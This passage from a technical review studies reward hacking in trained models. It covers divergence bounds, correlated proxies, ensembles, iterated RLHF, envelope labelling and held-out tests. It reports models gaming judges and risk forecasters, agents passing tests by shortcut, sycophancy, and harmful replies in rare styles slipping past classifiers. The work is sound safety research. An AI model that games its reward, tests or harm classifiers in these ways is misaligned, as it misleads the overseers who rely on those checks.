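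where σ is the standard deviation of the error under the reference model. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove this bound and show that nothing tighter holds in general, because an error proportional to w − 1 reaches it. The limit that Wachi and colleagues give for unsafe replies behind a filter has the same form, with σ = √(κ(1 − κ)) for a share κ of unsafe replies.

In the Pareto example, suppose that the proxy reward is entirely error. Then σ is about 0.87, and the two divergences move in opposite directions as the threshold rises:

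| Outputs favoured | New probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03 | 10¹² | 1,500 |
| Above 10⁹ | 1 in a million | 0.00005 | 10¹⁵ | 1,500 |
| Above 10¹² | 1 in a billion | 0.00000006 | 10¹⁸ | 1,500 |

The bound is loose here, since it allows a rise of about 870,000 at a chi-squared divergence of 10¹². But a developer who caps the divergence at 1 limits the rise to 0.87, and a model needs a divergence of at least three million to reach 1,500.

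This protection depends on σ being finite. With a Pareto tail of index 1.5, the average is finite but the variance is infinite. Giving outputs that score above t a total probability of 1,000/t then raises the average by about 3,000, while the chi-squared divergence falls from about 1,000 at t = 10⁶ to 1 at 10¹² and 0.001 at 10¹⁸, so a chi-squared penalty fails for the same reason as a KL penalty.

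For a harm classifier, the bound can guarantee that part of an improvement is real. Suppose the classifier flags 10% of the reference model's replies, including 1% of all replies that are harmless, and misses another 3% that are harmful, so 12% are truly harmful. The error is 1 for a missed harmful reply, −1 for a wrongly flagged one and 0 for the rest, so σ is about 0.2. Training then lowers the predicted rate from 10% to 4%.

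If it does so by making all flagged replies equally rarer and all others equally more common, the chi-squared divergence is 0.04, so the gap can have grown by at most 0.2 × 0.2, or four points. Since the predicted rate fell by six points, the true rate must have fallen by at least two. If training instead replaces the flagged replies with harmful ones that the classifier misses, the divergence is about 0.16 and the bound is nearly eight points, which is too large to guarantee any improvement. In that case the true rate has risen slightly, to 12.6%.

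### When the proxy correlates with the goal

According to Bakshi and Bose, Huang and colleagues showed that chi-squared regularisation gives guarantees for language models that KL regularisation cannot. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes Huang and colleagues' work as mainly theoretical and specific to learning from preference data. Its own result covers reinforcement learning in general, including agents that act over many steps.

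They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, over the situations and actions that the reference policy encounters, is r, where r is above zero. The two rewards can differ by any amount in situations the reference policy never reaches. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves.

The bound above leads to their main theorem. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of 1. The average of the remainder can change by at most √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, so

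gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²] / r.

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 at a divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.38 standard deviations. At a divergence of 9, even a proxy gain of 1.6 does not guarantee any true gain, because the bound is negative.

This theorem uses the divergence between the policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches a situation and takes an action there. The KL penalty in language-model training compares only the policies' choices of action in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues treat the two divergences as equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but over many steps they can differ. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, yet the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw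 and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a lower bound on the true reward.

They compared the penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and without a penalty the self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads so that motorway traffic flowed freely. For chat replies, a large reward model provided the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, where higher is better.

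| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

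Both penalties prevented the worst outcomes. Most of the further gain came from penalising occupancy instead of actions, since a KL penalty on occupancy also did well in the glucose task (−48.9). For chat replies, the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the spread between seeds under KL. The results for every penalty are also better than a developer could expect, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's weight using the true reward, which a developer could not observe.

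Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train for the worst case instead. Their policy maximises its reward under the least favourable of all reward functions that have correlation r with the proxy. The solution splits the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Writing P for the gain in the proxy,

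gain in true reward ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

In the example with r = 0.8, P = 0.9 and a divergence of 1, this raises the guarantee from 0.38 to 0.46. Both bounds become positive when P exceeds √(1 − r²) × √χ², so the newer one guarantees a larger improvement without certifying any additional policies.

In experiments on the same five environments, the robust policies had better worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case rewards follow partly from the robust method itself, which trains for the worst case. In a broader test, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic tasks. Their main method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

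They also found a practical weakness in the occupancy penalty. Nobody can calculate the ratio w exactly in these environments, so a separate neural network estimates it. In the original method this network received too little training, and the policy still visited situations that the reference policy never reached, where w is by definition infinite and the penalty should have been large enough to prevent such visits. More training of the network greatly reduced them. In the pandemic and glucose tasks the network detected none, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed rare events.

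### A test in a robot planner

Bakshi and Bose tested both kinds of penalty in simulated robots that plan by search. At each step, the planner draws 256 candidate plans around the one an imitation-trained policy would follow. It weights each plan by exp(predicted return/λ) and executes the first action of the weighted average. These weights are optimal under a KL penalty with β = λ, so a lower λ means the search optimises predicted return more strongly. Under a chi-squared penalty, the weights rise linearly with predicted return, and plans below a cut-off get no weight.

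The predicted return came from a reward model trained on preference labels. The first three tasks in the table used crowd-sourced or synthetic labels, and the fourth used 300 comparisons made by one of the researchers. The figures are average true returns.

| Planner | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy without search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
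| KL weights, λ = 3 | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| KL weights, λ = 0.01 | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Chi-squared weights, λ = 0.01 | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| Chi-squared weights, calibrated λ | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Hard search lowered the true return in every column, and with the human labels the robot did not open the drawer in any of the 20 runs. Switching to chi-squared weights at the same λ gave a clear improvement only on the cheetah task. Bakshi and Bose found that the two rules gave similar true returns when they moved equally far from the original proposals, and concluded that chi-squared weights help mainly by staying closer to those proposals.

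Choosing λ from the size of the error mattered more. Under the σ√χ² bound, chi-squared weights with λ × √χ² = σ give the best worst-case guarantee. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the predicted returns, no search can guarantee a gain. To estimate σ, Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of the planner's proposals by true return and counted how often the reward model ranked them the same way. With the human-labelled reward model, the resulting rule led to no search at all, and the robot opened the drawer every time.

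A deployed robot has no access to true returns, so a person would have to rank the pairs. When the researcher who had labelled the training data also ranked the calibration pairs, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. The rule cannot detect mistakes that the reward model shares with whoever calibrates it. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and most of its averages come from 10 runs.

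### Where the penalty acts

Even a penalty that acts in the right place may only have the same effect as stopping training earlier. This was the case for Gao and colleagues, whose KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. Their result is compatible with the benefit in the lie-detector experiments, since a penalty can keep a model from moving too far without improving each step.

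A penalty can also be applied at the wrong token, as Schwarzer and Niekum found when they trained Qwen3 models on toxic prompts from WildChat. By default, these models begin with a block of reasoning, and the KL penalty compared the trained and original models at the token that opens this block. The risk score, however, was based on the first token of a reply with reasoning switched off.

At the opening token, the models trained for forecastability looked almost unchanged, with KL divergences of at most 0.53 nats. At the first token of the reply, the divergence was 6.8 to 14.8 nats, depending on model size. The models began their replies to all 256 ordinary test prompts with the same two asterisks. When a model chooses one token with near certainty, the KL divergence is minus the log of that token's original probability. The original models would therefore typically have chosen the asterisks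 between about once in 900 times and once in 2.7 million times.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried 16 ordinary prompts on models of three sizes and got no usable replies. Models trained directly for low risk under the same penalty also collapsed. Forecast error and predicted risk had both improved, but Schwarzer and Niekum do not count this as evidence for their method.

Increasing the penalty weight did not consistently reduce the model's divergence from the original. For the 8-billion-parameter model, weights of 0.5, 2 and 5 gave KL divergences of 0.49, 0.57 and 0.37 nats at the opening token, and the predicted risk fell by about 80 orders of magnitude in each case. These were single runs, so the differences may be noise. The weight also only multiplied a measurement taken at the wrong token.

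In later runs, the penalty applied at the first token of the reply and had a tenth of its earlier weight, and the training included other limits on how the risk scores could change. The models then answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. Applying the penalty at the first token was probably not enough by itself, because a run that made this change but not all of the others gave degenerate replies to 9 of 16 prompts.

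The choice of token also affected how two training methods compared in the password game. Direct risk training changed the model over a hundred times more than forecastability training did when measured at the opening token, but only about twice as much at the first token of the reply.

### What a divergence limit covers

Deriving a limit on gaming from a limit on divergence requires some knowledge of the predictor's errors under the reference model. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the average error can rise by at most σ√(2K) at a KL divergence of K, the same limit that Aouad and colleagues use for rewards. A similar limit holds for errors confined to a fixed range.

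| Errors under the reference model | Largest rise with KL divergence K | Largest rise with chi-squared divergence C |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 1 | √(2K) | σ√C |
| Normal | σ√(2K) | σ√C |
| Heavy-tailed, finite variance | no limit | σ√C |
| Heavy-tailed, infinite variance | no limit | no limit |

The KL divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence for small changes, so the two limits nearly agree for normal errors. They differ more when a rare output becomes much more common.

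The σ in the table can be hard to estimate, because rare errors may dominate it. If a predictor overrates one reply in a million by 10,000 points, these errors alone make σ about 10. A developer who checks 1,000 replies has a 99.9% chance of missing them all and might estimate a σ close to zero.

The limits also concern averages over prompts. If training changes a model's behaviour by 20 nats on one prompt in a million, the average KL divergence rises by only 0.00002 nats. Raising the probability of a password leak from 11% to 50% adds about 0.47 nats on the affected prompt, but only about 0.0014 nats to the average if such prompts make up 0.3% of the total. In Schwarzer and Niekum's unprotected run, the highest leak probability rose by about as much as in this example, despite a KL penalty. The mask in their comparison run dealt with such increases more directly, because it blocked the gradient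 of any score that training would otherwise have raised.

Finally, a divergence penalty limits changes that would make the model safer as well as those that would make it more dangerous. If the reference model is already dangerous on some prompts, keeping the new model close to it preserves much of that danger, and a stronger penalty preserves more.

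## Distribution shift between evaluation, training and deployment

A divergence penalty compares the new model with the original on the training prompts. Users may send other kinds of prompt, where the penalty does not directly constrain the model and a forecast from evaluation prompts may not hold. Besides this shift in inputs, training also shifts the outputs that the predictor scores. For both shifts, the developer usually knows only an average, such as the average difference between two sets of inputs or the predictor's average error, and rare cases hardly affect an average.

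### Close distributions with distant worst cases

Suppose that a model's scores again rise by one point for each tenfold increase in rarity, but the model is safer than in the earlier examples. One evaluation input in 10,000 scores above −2, which corresponds to a leak probability of 0.06%. Deployment inputs are the same except that one in 5,000 is a new kind of jailbreak. The jailbreaks' scores start at 2, which corresponds to a leak probability of 87%, and also rise by one point for each tenfold increase in rarity among jailbreaks.

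A deployment of 10,000 inputs will contain two of these jailbreaks on average, and the score that one deployment input in 10,000 exceeds is above 2. Even a perfect forecast of that score for the evaluation distribution would be more than four points too low for deployment. Yet the KL divergence between the two distributions of scores is only about 0.0018 nats. The Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, is 0.0016 points.

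Schwarzer and Niekum prove that no limit on these two distances, however strict, can rule out a large gap in the tail at every deployment size. Choose any gap D and any limit above zero. For every large enough number of deployment inputs N, there are two distributions that respect the limit and whose one-in-N scores differ by at least D. The proof uses a mixture like the one above, in which a share 2/N of deployment inputs comes from a shifted copy of the evaluation distribution. If scores rise by one point for each factor of e in rarity, then

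KL divergence ≤ (3/N) × log(1 + 2e^D)

Wasserstein distance ≤ 2(log N + D)/N.

Both limits go to zero as N grows with D fixed. The new kind of input has a weight of only 2/N in an average over all inputs, but there is an 86% chance that at least one such input appears among N, and one is enough to determine the worst case. The chi-squared divergence, about 4 in the example, does somewhat better, but it also shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With the same gap and a billion inputs, it would be about 0.00004.

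The proposition does not show that every forecasting method fails at a given deployment size, and a pessimistic enough forecast would still be high enough. The gap can grow without limit only if the score has no upper limit, and leak probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

When the inputs shift, the gap between the two one-in-N scores adds a term to the forecast error. The occupancy term also arises because the fit set lacks rare inputs, but in that case they are missing by chance. A larger evaluation cannot help if the evaluation distribution contains none of the rare inputs.

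### Training for an expected shift

Schwarzer and Niekum tested an input shift with the smallest Qwen3 model in the password game. Each fit set contained 44 prompts from the mildest of five families. Each deployment set contained 887 prompts from three other families and four adversarial prompts, whose endings an optimiser had tuned to extract the password. The mild prompts all had leak probabilities below 0.007, while adversarial prompts had leak probabilities above 0.5 for 25 of the 40 passwords.

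| Squared forecast error on held-out passwords | Same families in both sets | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.08 | 13.83 |
| Original model, calibrated forecast | 0.739 | 1.184 |
| After forecastability training | 0.070 | 0.455 |

The shift increased the original model's typical error from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. Training reduced the squared error by a factor that averaged about 59 across ten seeds with the shift, and 61 without it. Dividing the average error before training by the average error after it gives lower factors, about 30 with the shift and 44 without it.

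Calibration alone reduced the error under shift by a factor of nearly 12, so much of the extra error must have been similar across passwords. Calibration and training could both exploit this because the developer's data had the same shift as the test, which used new passwords but the same prompt families. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore describe the shift as anticipated, and say that the experiment does not test an unforeseen one, such as a family of attacks invented after training.

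The two columns are also only loosely comparable. Schwarzer and Niekum turned off random resplitting for the shifted runs because it would have mixed the families. They also evaluated those runs at the point of lowest training error, and the others at the end of training. Two of the ten shifted runs diverged before they finished.

A second test, with the hardened version of the game, compared forecastability training with direct risk training under the same kind of shift. The final squared errors were 0.835 for forecastability training and 1.157 for direct risk training. The average improvement factors look much further apart, at 381 and 53, but two seeds with very large factors account for most of the difference. Training the model directly to be safer may therefore deal with an expected shift nearly as well as forecastability training.

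### Low average error and high regret

A shift in the outputs can make a predictor useless even if its test results were excellent. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarises an ICML 2025 paper written with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others. They study regret, how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best possible one. A reward model may have a low average error on its training data while the policy that maximises it has high regret, which they call an error–regret mismatch.

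They define a data distribution as safe if no such mismatch is possible. For a permitted average error ε and a permitted regret L, this means that whenever a reward model's average error on the distribution is at most ε, every optimal policy for that reward model has a regret below L.

If the data give some probability to every action in every situation, a small enough ε makes them safe, because the reward model must then be nearly right everywhere. But how small ε must be depends on the probability of the rarest case. If a reply makes up one billionth of the data, an error of a full point on that reply adds only a billionth of a point to the reward model's average error. Lukas and his co-authors conclude that the required accuracy cannot be achieved in most realistic settings.

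For a fixed ε, the data are unsafe if some bad policy produces only outputs that make up a small enough share of the data. A harm classifier with scores between 0 and 1 and an average error of at most 0.1% could rate every harmful reply in some unusual style as harmless, provided such replies made up less than 0.1% of its training data. Lukas gives the example of harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A model trained against the classifier could then switch to that style.

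Collecting better data can't always solve the problem. If there are 1,000 harmful styles that don't overlap, at least one of them makes up no more than 0.1% of any data set. Lukas and his co-authors prove that with enough bad policies of this kind, every data distribution is unsafe. They also derive an exact test for whether a data distribution is safe without regularisation, but it requires knowing the true reward.

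Regularisation makes a mismatch harder to produce but does not rule it out. There is a proof of this for training on human preferences with a KL penalty. The data are unsafe if, for every prompt, the original model has a possible reply that is both bad enough and unlikely enough.

Under the reweighting formula, a score about 25β points higher than the others turns a one-in-a-billion reply into 99% of the new model's output. With β = 1, an error of that size adds only 0.000000025 to the average error on the original model's replies. With a penalty ten times as strong, the error must be ten times as large, but it still adds almost nothing to the average. Restricting scores to a narrow range gives more protection. If all scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, training can multiply the odds of any group of replies by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

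These are worst-case results, in which a single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Lukas points out that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. A predictor with low error on the original model's replies may still have high error on the trained model's. Developers can make the predictor more cautious about unfamiliar replies, or collect labels for the replies that training is likely to make more common.

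### Ensembles and pessimistic estimates

An ensemble is a group of predictors trained for the same task with some random variation. Its members tend to agree on familiar outputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement can serve as a warning. A developer who wanted a pessimistic estimate of risk would use the highest of the members' estimates, or their average plus a penalty for disagreement.

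Taking the highest estimate from an ensemble of predictors helps more when the predictors make independent mistakes. If each of five predictors independently has a 10% chance of missing a given harmful style, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If all five were trained on the same data and the style was missing from those data, they may all miss it together. Taking the highest estimate also flags more harmless replies. If each predictor independently flags 5% of harmless replies, the highest of the five estimates flags 23%.

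Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined how independent different reward models' mistakes are. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each of three tasks, they fine-tuned every language model five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per size. On ordinary test data, each set of 25 had almost the same accuracy. For example, the smallest models averaged 65.8% on a summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

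The models' scores differed much more on optimised outputs. Given the same 16 outputs for summarisation or dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their top scores to different outputs more than half the time. The output that one model scored highest got a much lower score from reward models from other pretraining runs, while models from the same run also scored it too high. On summarisation, reinforcement learning reduced agreement further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

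This explains why ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both worked better than single models, but neither removed the errors that all members shared. For example, summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts.

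Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reported a more favourable result, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. They scored each response by either the lowest reward in the ensemble or the average reward minus a penalty for disagreement. With either rule, the larger model's score did not fall in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates. With the plain average, it fell when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

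The two papers disagree about the most pessimistic rule, which takes the lowest reward in the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it performed worse than the average, the median and the average minus one standard deviation. They also used human preference data, while Coste and colleagues used synthetic labels. Synthetic labels may lack some of the patterns in human judgements that cause every member of an ensemble to make the same error.

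Pessimistic rules have another problem when predictors are trained on preference data. Comparisons between two replies to the same prompt determine a reward only up to a constant for that prompt, so one predictor's reward may be the lowest only because its constant is lower. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected for this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero. Predictors trained on absolute labels, such as harmful or harmless, do not need this correction.

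Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing power that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a reward model with one shared body and three separate output layers, which reached a true score similar to that of three complete models. According to the review of related work in *UMM-RM* (2025), another comparison found that ensembles of small trainable add-ons were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of output layers. More recent designs combine specialised sub-models, which usually increases the computation needed for each prediction. Sharing more of the network saves computing power, but it may also make shared mistakes more likely, as shared pretraining did.

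### Retraining the predictor on new outputs

A predictor that fails on the new model's outputs can learn from them if someone labels them correctly. In iterated training, the current model writes replies, people label them, and the developer retrains the reward model on the labels. The developer then trains the model against the new reward model and repeats the process.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this cycle in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters against reward models with 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled replies to 1,000 instructions in each round. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

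In the first round, the true score fell sharply and became negative once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence in every variant that restarted from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Training on the pooled labels from all rounds produced the best reward models. Part of their advantage came from having more data, since models trained on a mixed sample of constant size did less well. Which round the labels come from also matters, because a reward model trained only on the latest round's labels prevented the collapse with no more data than the first model had.

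Restarting the language model from its original state in each round was also safer than continuing from the latest version. Runs that did not restart overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Averaging the parameters of earlier versions steadily improved the mean result, but the worst seeds still did not recover. However, restarting discards anything useful the model learned in earlier rounds.

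Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of predicted rewards with that of true rewards, because an average can hide differences among the highest rewards. As training moved the model further from its starting point, the distance between the distributions fell and then rose in every round, even in the later rounds, when the gap between the averages had become small. This is a reason to check the tail of a retrained risk predictor's predictions separately.

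Combining the reward models from all rounds, instead of their data, helped little when the models were small. With larger models, using either the average or the lowest of their rewards gave results close to those from pooling the data.

These experiments used small models and simulated labels that were always available. With real risks, a developer who waits for the model to exploit the predictor's mistakes must train a model that does so and then recognise the harmful outputs. The cycle also finds only mistakes that the current model makes often enough to appear among the labelled replies.

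### Choosing what to label before the final training

Envelope sampling is meant to collect the useful labels in one round. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, assume that a developer has a cheap judge and can afford a limited number of expert labels. The developer uses the labels to correct the judge, then trains the model against the corrected version. The developer must therefore decide which outputs the expert should label.

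Let the regret be the shortfall in true reward, net of the KL penalty, compared with training directly on the true reward. With β as the weight of the KL penalty (the paper uses its reciprocal), they prove that

regret ≤ coverage × remaining error / (2β).

The remaining error is the variance of the difference between the true reward and the corrected judge's reward, measured on the distribution from which the developer draws outputs for labelling. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability under a model that training might produce to its probability of being drawn for labelling. If the original model writes an output once in 10,000 times and the trained model might write it half the time, labelling the original model's outputs gives a ratio of 5,000 for that output. A small error on the labelled outputs then guarantees very little about the error on the trained model's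 outputs.

Since the developer does not know the true reward, the envelope covers a set of possible rewards. The envelope distribution gives each output a probability proportional to the highest probability that the output could have after training on any reward in the set. No other distribution has a lower worst-case coverage factor. If a labelling distribution has worst-case coverage factor C, each output's labelling probability must be at least its highest possible probability divided by C. The labelling probabilities add up to 1, so C must be at least the sum of the highest probabilities, which is the envelope distribution's coverage factor.

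Dandapanthula and colleagues choose a set of rewards close to the judge's. Under a model trained against the uncorrected judge, the difference between the judge and any reward in the set has a standard deviation of at most M and a range of at most B. If that model gives an output the probability s, the highest possible probability is

s / [s + (1 − s) × exp(−σ/β)], where σ = min{M/√(s(1 − s)), B}.

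With M/β = 0.5 and B/β = 5, the highest probability for an output with s = 0.5 is 0.73, about 1.5 times s. For an output with s = 0.0001, it is 0.0146, or 146 times s. Rare outputs are therefore far more likely under the envelope than under the judge-trained model. In practice, the developer can sample outputs from the judge-trained model and keep each one with a probability that depends on s.

The gain can be large if the judge overrates many rare outputs. In a simplified setting, the judge overrates 100 bad outputs that together make up 1% of what the original model writes, and each label corrects the judge only on the labelled output. About 1,500 labels from the envelope are enough to find all 100 with 95% probability, if the optimisation is strong enough to expose the judge's errors. Even with 7,100 labels from the original model, about a dozen or more of the bad outputs probably remain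 unlabelled. More generally, finding all K bad outputs with a total probability of p takes on the order of (K/p) log K labels from the original model, but only on the order of K log K from the envelope. No other distribution can do fundamentally better than the envelope.

In an experiment with clinical notes, an 8-billion-parameter judge rewarded complete documentation, and so favoured notes that listed vital signs nobody had measured. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the reference labels. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and a 4-billion-parameter model then trained against the revised judge.

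| | Untrained model | Labels on the original model's notes | Labels on envelope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality according to the reference (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

Eight notes from the original model have only about a 12% chance of including one with three or more invented vital signs, so labelling them usually revealed little. Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but its quality score was only slightly above the untrained model's. These figures are averages over three seeds.

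The other experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Users voiced a false belief about each of 58 trivia questions, and the model could give only the correct answer or the user's. The original model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, but training against a judge that rewarded agreement would raise this to 37.7%. Using 256 labels on the original model's answers still left the rate above 33%, while the same number of labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%.

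The guarantee depends on the true reward and the corrected judge both staying close to the original judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically cannot verify this. The theory also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. The clinical experiment used a language model in place of physicians. The method needs the probabilities of a model optimised against the flawed judge, so it does not entirely avoid producing one. When the judge overrated several bad outputs by different amounts, labelling that model's own outputs was not enough.

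### With and without samples from deployment

KL penalties and ensembles need no data from deployment. Retraining and envelope sampling need new labels, but a developer can collect these before release with its own prompts. None of these measures can show how the model will behave on kinds of prompts the developer does not have. Training on a shifted split addresses new prompts, but only if the developer can sample the kinds that users will send.

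A developer with scored samples from deployment can directly compare the tails of the evaluation and deployment score distributions, for instance by finding the score that 1 in 1,000 inputs exceeds in each. The size of the smaller sample limits how far into the tails this comparison can go, and Schwarzer and Niekum note that going further requires assumptions about the tails.

A limited release can supply such samples, but it would need to be large. The jailbreaks in the first example make up one input in 5,000, so a developer needs about 15,000 deployment inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A kind of input that doesn't appear among those 15,000 probably makes up less than one in 5,000, but it could still occur thousands of times in a billion inputs. Users may also change their behaviour after the wider release.

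A developer without samples can build a margin into the forecast. Suppose that high scores are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in evaluation, at every level above some threshold. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the one-in-N deployment score is then no higher than the one-in-ρN evaluation score, as long as it lies above the threshold, so the developer can forecast for ρN inputs instead of N. With ρ = 10, this would raise the forecast in the first example by one point, from a leak probability of 0.06% to 7%. The margin does not account for the forecast's own sampling error.

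Without deployment data, the developer has to guess ρ, and a safe value may be very large. In the first example, scores above 2 are about 20,000 times as common in deployment as in evaluation. To cover those jailbreaks, the developer would have to forecast for 200 million inputs instead of 10,000. Doing so from 99 evaluation inputs means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, twice as many as in any test by Jones and colleagues.

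## Held-out evaluation of the trained model

A test on new inputs usually reuses much of the training set-up, such as the kinds of task, the forecaster and the risk score. If gaming relies on something that the test shares with training, the test will not expose the gaming. A developer therefore needs to know what each test holds out from training, as well as how many new inputs it contains.

| Held out | Gaming it can expose | Still shared with training |
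|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Memorised inputs or a memorised split | Task sets, forecaster, risk score |
| Task sets, such as passwords | Improvements limited to the training tasks | Forecaster, risk score |
| Forecaster | Scores shaped to suit one extrapolation rule | Risk score |
| Risk score | Failures moved to where the old score does not look | Errors that both scores make |
| A direct measure of the harm | Errors common to all the scores | At most the kinds of input |

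Withholding more from training does not help if the developer then measures only forecast error. In Schwarzer and Niekum's unprotected run, forecast error fell even on test passwords that were new to the model, while the probability of a leak rose. A developer can detect this by comparing the model's risk before and after training, which requires no new forecaster or score.

### New inputs and new tasks

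Evaluating on held-out inputs works well against memorisation. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with language models as judges. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, so most of this exploitation was specific to individual questions.

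Held-out inputs work less well when they closely resemble the training inputs. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark that uses held-out tests to detect coding agents that cheat. A program written only to satisfy the visible tests should fail the held-out ones. In three cases, however, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 used a shortcut that passed both sets, because the problem's test cases were poorly distributed. The held-out tests also wrongly flagged honest programs, though each of these programs failed only one test.

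### A different forecaster on the same scores

Schwarzer and Niekum repeated the forecasts with five variants of the forecasting rule that training had not used, to check whether training had merely suited the model to one rule. Two variants fitted the line to a different number of scores, one to 5 and one to 20, instead of 10. Two others used different rules for assigning a rarity to each rank. The fifth replaced the line with a generalised Pareto distribution, a more flexible curve for tails.

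On natural prompts, the forecast improved in all 60 combinations of four model sizes, three seeds and five variants. The squared error, pooled over seeds, fell by factors of 3 to 280. However, these models' replies had collapsed into asterisks. All five variants used the same risk score, and none used the complete replies. The 60 results also come from only 12 trained models, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent tests.

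Schwarzer and Niekum rely instead on the hardened password game. For the smallest model, the squared error fell by a factor of 171 with the forecaster used in training and by factors of 153 to 267 with the variants. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it fell by factors of 309 to 632 with the variants. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have depended on the particular number of fit scores or the rule for assigning rarities.

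The test does not rule out two other ways of gaming the predictor. Compressing all the scores reduces the error in ψ by the same factor for every line-based variant. All the variants also forecast for the same deployment size, so they could miss errors that cancel only at that size.

### A constant that forecasts well

Forecast accuracy can also be misleading when nearly all the worst cases are alike. Suppose the worst prompt for each of 20 passwords extracts it between 90% and 100% of the time. A forecaster that always predicts 100% is never wrong by more than 0.05 orders of magnitude, and its mean squared error is at most about 0.002, even though it cannot tell one password from another. If a 21st password has a worst-case leak probability of 0.01%, the forecast is wrong by four orders of magnitude, and the mean squared error rises to about 0.8.

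The password games contained many such cases. In the first run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the worst leak probability was at least 99% for 16 of the 21 combinations of seed and held-out password. On the hardened game, always forecasting certain leakage gave a squared error of only 0.639 for this model.

Calibration can produce a nearly constant forecast without the developer noticing. If the worst cases in the training tasks hardly vary, or the forecasts carry little information about them, the fitted multiplier, or slope, is close to zero and every task gets nearly the same forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum found slopes near zero in a gridworld, a simple navigation task, even after training. On the hardened game, they checked the slope, the absolute errors and the improvement factor.

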